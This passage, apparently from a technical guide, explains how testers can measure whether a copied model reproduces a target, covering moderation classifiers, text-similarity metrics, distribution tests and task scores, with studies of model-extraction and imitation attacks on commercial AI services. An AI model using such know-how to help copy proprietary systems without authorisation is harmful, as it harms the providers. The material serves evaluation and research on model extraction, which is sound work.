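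PluRule's pairs are looser, because the two comments come from the same discussion but can differ in many ways. Hartmann and colleagues used much tighter pairs to test whether scores changed with the group mentioned, which should make no difference. They replaced words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts, and compared the scores from five commercial services. Sentences with "gay" received hate scores 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, while the average gap for the broader label "LGBTQ+" was 0.05.

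A faithful copy of one of these services should reproduce its bias, even though no written rule requires it. But all five services were biased against terms for LGBTQIA+ people, so finding the same bias in another model would be weak evidence of copying.

### What the published rules already predict

Anyone can predict many of a platform's removals by reading its rules, so the right baseline for judging a copy is a model that has the published rules but no access to the target's decisions.

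In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) used GPT-3.5 to predict moderators' decisions in 95 subreddits. They gave the model each subreddit's description and rules, then asked whether it would remove each comment in a sample. For each subreddit, they sampled 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that they had not. The median accuracy was 64%, with a precision of 83% and a recall of 40%. Recall was 68% on r/movies but only 11% on r/askscience, where many decisions require outside knowledge.

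The 83% is high partly because half of the comments had been removed. If a subreddit with the median precision and recall removed only 2% of comments, the model's precision would be about 9%. This floor may also be too low, because the comments date from 2016 and 2017 and some rules may have changed before the researchers collected them.

Moderators' decisions remain hard to predict, even with newer models. Alipour and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5 Mini, the rules of the 24 subreddits and a sample with equal numbers of removals and approvals. The best model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. On cases that human moderators had decided without dispute, its F1 averaged over the two outcomes was 0.61, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

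On random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard, a model specialised in detecting unsafe content, had an F1 of 0.14 in Majumdar and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. A tester who picked Llama Guard as the control would set the floor far too low. More detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that written rules in a prompt can't fully control a model's behaviour. A tester should therefore try several models with all the public rules and use the one that best predicts the target.

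A copy can beat this floor by learning rules that the platform doesn't publish. Bluesky keeps the detailed rules for its human moderators private. On Reddit, Alipour and colleagues found a filter that enforced a ban on transgender topics by searching for "tren", which led it to remove a comment containing "entrenched". Nobody could have predicted that removal from the published rules, but someone who saw enough of the filter's decisions might work out the rule behind it.

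Past decisions may be public too, since some subreddits publish their moderation logs. Majumdar and colleagues found that showing a model earlier decisions worked about as well as giving it the rules (F1 of 0.59 and 0.60, respectively). Comparing the copy with a second control that has both the rules and the public decisions would measure how much the copy-maker's own queries added.

### When moderators disagree

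The tester can again estimate the ceiling by submitting the same posts to the target twice. Suppose the target in the earlier example sees its 10,000 posts again and removes 160 of the original 200, plus 40 others. Its precision and recall against its own earlier decisions are both 80%, so the copy's 75% is close to the ceiling. If a model given only the published rules reached 60%, the copy would have covered three quarters of the range between floor and ceiling. The target has to make a new decision on each post, because a platform that recognises an identical post and reuses its old decision will seem perfectly consistent.

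Human moderators are often inconsistent. *Venire* (2024) cites two studies in which moderators reviewed comments from large subreddits, and their judgements differed from the real outcomes 28% and 26% of the time. The rate across all posts is probably much lower, because most posts are plainly acceptable. Written standards help only partly. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic posts from Facebook, and their agreement was measured with a version of kappa for several raters. It was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's standards and 0.37 when they followed their own opinions. As with other targets whose answers vary, this disagreement doesn't strictly limit how well a copy can do.

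In Alipour and colleagues' data, 13.5% of actions belonged to disputed cases, in which moderators took opposite actions on the same item. The paper gives conflicting counts of the disputes that involved bots, but in the usual dispute a bot removed a comment and a person restored it. A tester therefore has to specify whether the copy should predict the first decision or the last. A copy that matches the bot's initial decisions almost perfectly could still be wrong about which comments stay on the site.

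Disputed cases also need their own baseline. On cases where human moderators had disagreed, the best model's average F1 fell from 0.61 to about 0.51, hardly better than guessing. A copy that agrees modestly with the target on these cases may have learned more about it than one that agrees closely on easy cases.

### How much separate services differ

If the target is a commercial scoring service, comparing rival services also helps estimate how much agreement to expect without copying. Hartmann and colleagues audited five services in 2024, using over five million queries and four datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table covers two of the datasets, Civil Comments, which contains fairly long comments by people, and ToxiGen, which contains machine-written texts that are often hateful without using slurs.

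| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
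| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

(OpenAI's two error rates on ToxiGen imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper gives 70.3%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

The audit compares each service with human labels, not with the other services, but the error rates limit how often any two can agree. On Civil Comments, Google's service flagged 58.4% of harmless texts and Perspective flagged 3.3%, so they disagreed on at least 55.1% of harmless texts. They also disagreed on at least 19.1% of hateful texts, so their overall agreement was at most about 63%, even though the same parent company owns both. For Amazon and Perspective, the same calculation puts agreement between 80% and 91.5%. Of these two pairs of independent services, only Amazon and Perspective could agree on 90% of the texts.

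These limits depend on the thresholds. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but it gave a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts.

### New thresholds and silent updates

If a platform changes its removal threshold after someone copies its model, the copy's measured precision and recall can change even though the copy hasn't. Suppose a copy reproduces the target's scores exactly and both remove the same 200 posts. The target then raises its threshold and removes only the 120 posts with the highest scores. The copy's recall stays at 100%, but its precision drops from 100% to 60%. For a more cautious copy that had always removed just those 120 posts, recall would rise from 60% to 100%. Comparing scores avoids this problem. If testers can see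 only decisions, they can adjust the copy's threshold on one set of posts and measure agreement on another.

Changes to the model itself are harder to correct for. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, studied Perspective, which scores text for toxicity. In February 2023, they rescored about 99,000 sentence openings that other researchers had scored by September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5, the usual threshold for toxicity, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Only 232 moved from non-toxic to toxic.

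By these counts, a perfect copy of the 2020 service tested against the 2023 version would have a recall of about 98% but a precision of only 53%, and would agree with that version on 89% of the texts. A tester who didn't know about the updates would conclude that the copy flagged far too much.

Scores can also change over shorter gaps. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark then about six months old, and one model moved from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity. They also found large changes in the scores of a recently published method, with no announcement from Perspective that would explain them.

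*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change behind a service's name. In *version drift*, the provider delivers the same model in a different way. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or withdraws the model. Either can make an old test result obsolete, and it is impossible to tell from the result alone.

Dated model names reduce the risk of product drift. OpenAI's *Moderations*, a reference page for developers, lists a version dated 26 September 2024 as well as a "latest" option. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI's announcement of that generation of the service, says the upgrade added categories and recalibrated the scores, so a score of 0.6 may not mean what it did before.

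Providers don't announce every change to their moderation systems. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly sent texts from a set of 3,121 to OpenAI's moderation service and several language models during the summer of 2025. It detected both announced and unannounced changes. Someone testing a copy can check for such changes by sending the target the same posts at the start and end of the test. If its answers differ by more than their normal variation, the target has probably changed.

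The control model can also change over time. When Kumar and colleagues ran the same prompts and comments through the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, median recall fell from 63% to 40% and precision rose from 75% to 83%. A copy's recall would therefore have looked much more impressive with the June version as the control than with the March version. A tester can prevent this by using a downloadable model and keeping the file.

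Some targets are shut down. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After the shutdown, testers can still compare a copy's scores with these, but they can't send Perspective new matched pairs or repeat a query to check its consistency. Because both the scores and the datasets are public, they may not be independent data.

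## Comparing generated text

A language model can answer the same question in many acceptable ways, and most services deliberately vary the answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the service draws one at random. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities used in the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the service always takes the most likely one (greedy decoding).

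In their survey of language-model extraction, Zhao and colleagues say the copy-maker aims to minimise the difference between the two models' outputs. This difference is easy to define for labels, but a tester comparing text has to choose among several measures, each of which can give badly wrong results for some copies.

### Five good answers

Suppose a tester asks a target model and three copies of it to name a grey cat, many times each. The target answers with one of five good names, each with a 20% chance.

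| Copy | Matches the target | Matches itself when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random from the same five names (a perfect copy) | 20% | 20% |
| Always gives the same one of the five | 20% | 100% |
| Picks at random from five other good names | 0% | 20% |

Whichever of the five names a copy gives, the target has a one in five chance of giving the same one. Agreement is therefore 20% for both the perfect copy and the copy that always gives the same name. The third copy scores zero, although it is just as useful to someone naming a cat.

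Agreement is even less informative for longer answers. If two answers from the same model have a 90% chance of matching at each successive token, they will be identical over 50 tokens only about 0.5% of the time.

A tester who can set the temperature to 0 removes most of this randomness, but then compares only each model's most likely tokens. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, argue that a test should cover the whole range of answers because users often sample from models. In the cat example, the perfect copy and the single-name copy could both match the target every time at temperature 0.

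### Exact match and word overlap

Exact match is the share of prompts on which two texts are identical, usually after the tester has standardized capitalization and spacing. It works for short answers with one correct form, such as a date or the letter of a multiple-choice option, but it counts any change of wording as a mismatch.

BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Bleu* to evaluate machine translation, gives partial credit. The tester takes every sequence of one, two, three and four words in the copy's texts and finds the share that also occurs in the target's text for the same prompt. Each sequence in the target's text can count as a match only once. If pₙ is the share for sequences of n words, over the whole test set,

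BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short texts. It is 1 if the copy's texts are at least as long in total as the target's, and e^(1 − r/c) if they are shorter, where r is the target's total length and c is the copy's. Most papers multiply the result by 100.

BLEU detects shared phrasing, so it can miss shared meaning. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "people like foreign cars". BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to this sentence than "consumers prefer imported cars", which means the same thing. When BLEU counts sequences of up to two words, they score 32 and 0 respectively.

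### Embedding similarity

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to recognise paraphrases. A language model such as BERT converts each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets a different vector in a text about rivers than in one about loans. The tester then compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

- Recall R matches each token in the target's text to the most similar token in the copy's text and averages the similarities.
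- Precision P does the same from the copy's text to the target's.
- The usual score combines them as F = 2PR/(P + R).

In tests on 363 translation and captioning systems, BERTScore generally tracked human judgements better than BLEU did. Across 16 systems translating German into English, its correlation with human scores was 0.999, against 0.971 for BLEU. It did worse than BLEU on Turkish into English (0.499 against 0.657), but with only five systems the difference was not statistically significant. Because these experiments compared each system's output with translations or captions written by people, they support using BERTScore to rank systems by quality but not to decide whether one system copied another.

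Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version, (F − b)/(1 − b), where F is the raw score and b is the average score of a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences. A rescaled score of 0 means that two texts are about as similar as unrelated sentences. This baseline is far too low for a test of copying, because two independent models answering the same question will at least write about the same subject.

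### Style, length and topic

A similarity score can rise without any shared ability. Suppose the prompt says that a train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes, and asks when it arrives. The target replies, "The train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at 15:45." One copy writes the same sentence but ends it with the wrong time, 15:35. Another correctly replies, "Quarter to four," which shares no words with the target's reply.

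| Measure | Same wording, wrong time | Different wording, right time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | no | no |
| BLEU | 92 | 0 |
| BERTScore | probably high, since 13 of 14 words are the same | probably much lower |
| A careful rater asked whether the answers agree | no | yes |

The first copy has learned the target's phrasing but gets the sum wrong. Over a whole test, shared habits such as opening every reply with the same polite phrase or formatting it as a list would raise word overlap in the same way.

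Length can have as strong an effect. If a copy reproduces the first half of every answer word for word and then stops, all its word sequences match, but the penalty for short texts cuts its BLEU score from 100 to 37.

Such differences also appear in real copies. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports rescaled BERTScores of 0.337 and 0.073 for two copies that were both about 61% accurate on tasks.

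A tester can estimate how much of a score comes from topic and general style by comparing the copy's answers with the target's answers to other questions, since any similarity that remains can't come from answering the same question. The tester can then measure how much the topic adds by comparing the target's answers with an independent model's answers to the same questions.

### Ratings by people or models

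Raters can recognise that "quarter to four" and "15:45" are the same time, but the result depends on what the tester asks them. Asking whether two answers say the same thing measures agreement. If the tester asks which answer is better, the result measures quality instead, and a copy can win with answers the target would never give.

Raters are easiest to mislead when they can't check the content. A fluent, confident reply about a drug dose may look equivalent to the target model's even if the dose is wrong. Language models are cheaper than human raters, but they may make the same mistakes as the models they judge or favour answers written in their own style.

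With both kinds of rater, the tester should hide which model wrote each answer and vary the order. The tester should also mix in pairs of answers from the target to the same question, and pairs in which one answer is a version of the other with a deliberate error. Suppose raters call 80% of copy–target pairs equivalent. That is close to the highest rate the tester could expect if they say the same of 85% of target–target pairs, but it means little if they also accept half of the pairs with deliberate errors.

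### Token probabilities

If the interface returns probabilities, the tester can compare the models even when they produce different words. For example, the tester can give both models the target's text up to each position, calculate the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities, as with a classifier's scores, and average over all positions.

Another is *perplexity*, which depends on how much probability the copy gives to text that the target wrote:

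perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × the sum of log q(yᵢ))

Here L is the number of tokens, and q(yᵢ) is the probability the copy gives to token i, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. In the cat example, if each name is one token, the perfect copy gives each of the five names a probability of 1/5 and has a perplexity of 5. The copy that always gives the same name has an infinite perplexity, because it gives the other four a probability of 0. Perplexity can therefore distinguish between two copies with identical agreement.

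The target's perplexity on its own answers is 5, so a copy that also has a perplexity of 5 on them isn't a poor one. The difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities measures how far the copy is from the target, and on average it equals the KL divergence per token. For a copy with a perplexity of 6, the difference would be log(6/5), or about 0.18.

These measures detect differences that a few samples of text might not show, but they also depend on settings such as temperature. The same model gives different probabilities at temperatures of 0.5 and 1. Figures per token aren't comparable between models that divide text into different tokens, although a tester can compare perplexity per character. Perplexity can also be low without copying, because any good language model gives high probability to stock phrases.

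The main obstacle is access to the models' probabilities. KL divergence requires both models' probabilities, but perplexity requires only the copy's probabilities and the target's text. A tester who has the copy's file can therefore calculate the copy's perplexity even if the target returns only text. Without the target's probabilities, however, the tester can't calculate the target's perplexity on its own text, and has to compare the copy with a control model instead.

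### Copied translation systems

BLEU, a simple text score, worked fairly well in an early study of copied text generators. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) first built their own target, which translated German TED talks into English by greedy decoding. They trained copies on its translations, then used BLEU to compare each copy's output with human translations, as a measure of quality, and with the target's output. The target itself scored 34.6 against the human translations.

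| Model | BLEU against human translations | BLEU against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with the target's design and source sentences | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| Copy with other source sentences, three times as many | 33.9 | 67.7 |
| Copy with another design | 34.2 | 66.2 |
| Copy with another design and other sentences | 33.8 | 63.2 |
| Two models that differ only in random seed, with no copying | – | 62.1 |

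Similarity to the target varies by 6.5 points across the four copies, while quality varies by only 0.6, so similarity distinguishes the copies much better. All four also score higher on similarity than the pair that involved no copying.

That pair is a strict baseline, because both models learned from the same data. A rival trained on different data would probably be less similar. Even so, the last copy is only 1.1 points above the baseline, and the paper gives no margin of error.

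A score below the floor would not rule out copying either. Wallace and colleagues also tested a defence in which the target sometimes returned a different but accurate translation, chosen to interfere with the copy's training. Depending on the setting, the copy's BLEU against the target fell from 69.7 to 63.9, 57.8 or 53.5. The last two are below the 62.1 of the pair without copying, even though the copy had learned entirely from the target's answers.

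The researchers then copied three commercial services that translate English into German, using about 4.5 million English sentences and each service's translations of them. On news text, the copies came within 0.6 points of the services' quality. Compared with the services' own translations, the copies' output had BLEU scores of 65.6 for Google, 67.7 for Bing and 69.0 for Systran.

These figures are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how a model that hadn't copied Google would score. The 62.1 comes from another language direction and another kind of text. Wallace and colleagues did train a suitable control, a model of the same design that learned from public translations of the same news dataset, but they used it only to test whether inputs crafted to fool it would also fool Google. Those inputs fooled Google about half as often as inputs crafted with the copy. The control's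 BLEU score against Google's translations would have shown how much of the 65.6 required copying.

Systran translated the physics term "boson" as "Sohn", the German for "son", and its copy made the same mistake. Google, Bing and their copies all wrote "Boson". This strange shared error is more telling than the averages, but BLEU gives it no more weight than any other matching word.

Text scores such as BLEU work well for translation because the source sentence determines most of the answer, including the facts, names and numbers, and usually the approximate length and order. The target in the first experiment also translated a given sentence the same way every time. A request for weekend trip ideas determines very little of the answer, and one model may recommend different towns in different formats each time it is asked. Even a perfect copy would then have a low BLEU score against its target,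 so the scores of 63 to 70 don't show what a copied chatbot should reach.

### Comparing whole distributions

A tester can collect many answers from each model and ask whether both collections could have come from the same source, instead of comparing one answer with another. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao and colleagues developed one to check whether companies that host Meta's openly available Llama models were serving the model that Meta had released.

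Their examples show why one answer isn't enough to compare two models. Asked to continue a text about a book of interviews with horror-film figures, the original Llama-3 8B named one publisher and year in its first answer, a different publisher and year in its second, and neither in its third. The version hosted by the company Perplexity gave "St. Martin's Press, 1988" all three times. The original could have produced any one of the hosted version's answers, but their lack of variety suggests that the two models differ.

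The test uses a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

MMD = (average similarity of two answers from the target) + (average similarity of two answers from the copy) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each)

The tester compares only answers to the same prompt, then averages over prompts. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the three copies in the cat example have these values:

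- The perfect copy has 0.2 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.2, or 0.
- The copy that always gives the same name has 0.2 + 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 0.8.
- The copy with five other names has 0.2 + 0.2 − 0, or 0.4.

Exact matches between long texts are too rare to compare models with small samples. Gao and colleagues therefore counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. This is quick and needs few samples, but it can miss a difference in how words combine. Suppose one model outputs "hot tea" or "iced coffee", each half the time, and another outputs "hot coffee" or "iced tea", each half the time. Both models use each word equally often at each position, so the MMD is 0 even though they never give the same answer.

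A measured MMD is rarely exactly 0, so the tester needs to know how large it could be by chance. One method is to pool the answers, shuffle them into two new groups and recalculate the MMD, repeating the shuffle many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the measured one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

### How well the test works

Gao and colleagues measured the test's *power*, the share of trials in which it detects a real difference, by comparing models with altered versions of themselves. Some versions stored the parameters less precisely to reduce computing costs (quantisation), and others carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Each model generated ten continuations of each of 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, with up to 50 tokens per continuation and a temperature of 1. Median power was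 77.4%, but power varied greatly between models.

| Model | Watermarked | 4-bit parameters | 8-bit parameters | The same model again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The last column is the rate of false alarms. For Gemma-2 9B with 8-bit parameters, the test did no better than that.

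Counting only exact matches worked much worse on these prompts. It detected the 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B just 5% of the time, but 77% of the time on programming problems, where identical answers are more common.

Larger changes were easier to detect. The test distinguished most pairs of different models every time, even when it compared characters instead of tokens, which lowers its power. The exceptions were pairs within the Llama family. The test also nearly always detected a change in temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5. When a model had brief extra training on 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected a difference in its continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time.

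In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial versions of four Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's releases. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports weaker results. In its tests on smaller models with quantised parameters, power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The paper also found large MMDs between versions of the same model running on different software, so a tester could mistake a difference in software for a difference between models.

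Other tests use the probabilities that models assign to text. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that needs probabilities only from the reference model. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the service under test and typically 100 from the reference model, then uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the single answer among them. If the two models are the same, that answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the best tests that used probabilities had more power than tests that didn't when there were fewer than 1,000 samples, but less power with larger sample sizes.

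### A useful copy need not be identical

A two-sample test checks whether two models have exactly the same distribution of answers. A copy trained on a target's answers almost never matches the target's distribution exactly, so with enough samples even a very good copy will fail the test. When the test compared characters, going from 10 to 50 answers per prompt raised its power to detect the 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B from 30% to 96%.

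Failing the test is a poor indicator of how useful a model is. Fireworks' hosted version of Llama-3.1 8B failed every time when tested on programming problems, yet it solved 68% of the problems, compared with 67% for Meta's release. Similarly, a copy could do everything its maker wants and still differ detectably from the target.

Passing a test for identical output is also weak evidence that two models are the same, unless the test had enough statistical power to detect the differences that matter. With 250 answers from each, Llama-3.1 8B and its 8-bit version would pass as identical more than 90% of the time.

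For a claim of copying, the size of the MMD is more useful than the test's verdict, because the tester can compare the copy's distance from the target with a control model's distance. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually gave similar answers, even when they differed greatly in size, and suggest that shared training data is the reason. A small MMD is therefore not enough to show copying. For scale, in their tests the version of Llama-3 8B hosted by Perplexity was 0.03 from Meta's release, about as far as Llama-3 8B was from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

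### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the copy give the same short, fixed answer? | exact match |
| Does it use the same wording? | BLEU |
| Does it say the same thing in any words? | ratings, with BERTScore as a cheaper first check |
| Does it give high probability to what the target writes? | perplexity or KL divergence |
| Is it the same model with the same settings? | a two-sample test |
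| How close is its whole range of answers to the target's? | the size of the MMD |
| Is it as good at the job? | none of these; the tester has to check whether its answers are correct |

Whichever measure the tester chooses, the report should include the target's similarity to itself, which the tester can find by sending it the same prompts twice. Suppose two sets of a target chatbot's own answers have a BLEU of 30 against each other, and a control model scores 22 against the target. A copy that scores 28 has then covered three quarters of the distance from the control to the target's own level, even though 28 is low compared with the translation results.

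As with labels, the copy's similarity to the target can exceed the target's similarity to itself, so the tester should also measure how similar the copy's answers are to one another. In the cat example, this would show that the copy always gives the same name.

All these comparisons need both models to run with the same settings, including the temperature, the maximum length and any hidden instructions that the service adds to the prompt. For example, the standard template for Llama-3.1 inserts the current date before the user's message. Gao and colleagues found that the hosting companies' versions apparently left the date out, so they removed it from their own copy to make the comparison fair.

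## Measuring a copied language model on tasks

A suite of tasks with checkable answers can show whether a copy can do the same work as the target, which text similarity can't show. The tester might use arithmetic problems, multiple-choice exam questions, or programming exercises with tests that the code must pass. Each model gets a score based on whether its answers are correct, regardless of their wording.

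The score alone is still hard to interpret, because people who copy a language model usually start with a capable public model and train it further on the target's answers (fine-tuning). A copy that scores 70% may have scored 65% before fine-tuning.

### Gap closed

The tester can allow for this by scoring the starting model, the target and the copy on the same items:

gap closed = (copy − starting model) / (target − starting model)

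If the starting model scores 40%, the target 80% and the copy 70%, the copy has gained 30 points and closed 75% of the 40-point gap. This figure is 0% if training didn't change the score, negative if training lowered it, and above 100% if the copy beats the target.

| Task | Starting model | Target | Copy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 40% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Medical questions | 40% | 80% | 44% | 10% |
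| Average | 40% | 80% | 57% | 42.5% |

The copy has acquired most of the target's lead in equations and almost none of its lead in medicine. The average of 42.5% could be misread as about half the lead on every task, so a report should give each task's result separately.

Averaging the ratios can be worse still. Suppose that on a third task the starting model scores 80%, the target 81% and the copy 83%. The copy has gained three points on a one-point gap, a ratio of 300%, which lifts the mean of the three ratios to 128%. Adding up the points across the tasks before dividing gives 37 points gained out of a total gap of 81, or 46%.

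Small gaps also magnify sampling error. With 1,000 items, and treating the three scores as independent, the 75% for equations has a margin of error of about nine points. If the starting model scored 76%, the target 80% and the copy 79%, the copy would again have closed 75% of the gap, but the margin of error would be about 80 points. The tester should therefore exclude tasks on which the target barely beats the starting model before scoring the copy.

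### The same training without the target

The gap-closed measure counts the copy's whole gain as coming from the target, but some of it may come from the extra training itself. Such training can teach a model the format of a test or improve skills it already had, regardless of who or what wrote the training answers.

To measure how much of a copy's improvement came from the target's answers, the tester trains a control model from the same starting model, for equally long and on the same questions, but without the target's outputs. Most claims of copying lack this control. Suppose the starting model scores 40% on a set of equations, the copy scores 70%, and the control scores 62%. Then 22 of the 30 points the copy gained were available without the target, and only 8 came from the target's answers.

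As with classifiers, the control can train on correct answers or on a different model's answers. A language model can also train on its own answers, which shows the effect of training without answers from another source.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a real version of this control in *Phantom Gains*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a public model with about 8 billion parameters, on three rounds of 256 maths problems. In one version, it learned from solutions by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model from OpenAI. In the others, it learned from its own solutions, limited to either those with the correct answer or those whose answer matched the majority of its attempts. Most versions kept about 250 solutions in the first round. They tested it on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

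| Source of the solutions | Change in accuracy, one figure per training run |
|---|---|
| Larger model | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 points |
| Own solutions, majority answer | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 points |
| Own solutions, correct answer | +1.8 points |

Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the larger model's solutions. The comparison was imperfect because the larger model wrote longer solutions, so its student probably trained on more text.

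A control can also show which part of a teacher's help mattered. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) studies a model whose teacher is the same model in "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering. The teacher normally sees a worked solution as well as the problem. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, still achieved a substantial part of its gain when the teacher saw only the problem, without the solution.

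### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known case of a copy that impressed raters but did poorly on tests. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, an early public model from Meta, on ChatGPT answers that others had collected. The data included about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their chats.

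About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge and found the same trends.

But on tests with checkable answers, which covered exam questions, programming and factual questions, the copies did no better than their starting models, and more ChatGPT data did not help. To try a narrow kind of imitation, the researchers also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained separate copies on those.

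| Natural Questions score | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17 | 20 |
| Copy from broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Copy from similar questions | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 31 |
| Gap closed, broad conversations | −50% | −45% |
| Gap closed, similar questions | 36% | 64% |

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before training and 81% after training on the most data. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. By the same formula, training closed 97% of the gap for lists, although the model's factual score had fallen.

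Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the raters mistook confident, well-organised answers for correct ones. The researchers had also removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, so the ratings didn't cover coding, one of the abilities that had failed to improve.

The factual scores need some caution too. Natural Questions requires an exact match with a short answer, so a copy trained on long conversations may give the right fact but lose the point because it answers in a paragraph. The researchers suspect that conversational training conflicts with the tests. The narrow copies may also have gained partly by learning to answer in a few words. A control trained on 6,000 short answers written by people would have shown how much of the gain came from this.

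### What later distillation changed

The 2023 paper argued that fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge a model already has, and that a better starting model helps more than further imitation. The AIME results show that imitation can transfer more than style. Training on a few hundred worked solutions per round raised Qwen3-8B's score from about 18% to between 31% and 34% on problems not in the training data.

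Some of the improvement was on problems that the starting model almost never solved. Xu and colleagues identified 22 problems that it had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Training on the larger model's solutions produced a significant improvement on 8 to 11 of them, compared with 0 to 2 for the versions trained on their own solutions. For the ten problems that the starting model had never solved, the difference could have been due to chance.

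These results are compatible with the earlier success of narrow imitation, since both the training and the test were in mathematics. They don't show that imitating a model in one subject carries over to others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, found a case where it apparently didn't. DeepSeek had distilled its R1 model's reasoning into several Qwen models, but these succeeded too rarely on customer-service tasks with software tools for the researchers to analyse how they worked. (The Qwen models may have been poor at such tasks to begin with.)

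### Choosing the tasks

In their survey of language-model extraction, Zhao and colleagues distinguish attempts to copy a model's general abilities from attempts to copy one particular ability. To test a claim that general abilities were copied, a test suite has to include tasks that the copy-maker's queries didn't cover. If the claim is about one ability, those tasks serve as a comparison.

| Tasks | What a large gap closed suggests |
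|---|---|
| Covered by the queries | the copy learned what its maker trained it to do |
| Not covered by the queries | the training improved the model more widely, with or without the target's help |
| The target is unusually good or bad at them | the copy learned something that few other models could have taught it |

An outside tester who doesn't know the queries should choose many different subjects and look for an uneven pattern of gains.

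Tasks that the target does unusually badly are especially useful, because ordinary training on correct answers would be unlikely to give the copy the same weakness. Suppose the starting model scores 50% on questions about calendar dates, the target scores 30%, and the copy scores 35%. The formula gives (35 − 50)/(30 − 50), or 75%, so the copy has acquired most of the target's weakness.

Overlap between the test and a model's training data (contamination) makes a copy look too good if the copy saw the test items, but it can also lower gap closed if the target saw them. If the target scores 80% on the equations but would have scored 70% without having seen some of them, the copy with 70% has closed the whole gap, not the measured 75%.

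Newly written items again help. Half of the AIME problems in the experiment date from 2026, after Qwen3-8B's training data ended in March 2025. But new sets are often small. If a model scores 32% on 30 problems, the margin of error for its performance on similar problems is about 17 points, however many times it attempts each one.

### Equal totals, different items

Two copies can have the same score and the same gap closed even if they learned different things. In an invented example, the target answers 80 of 100 questions correctly.

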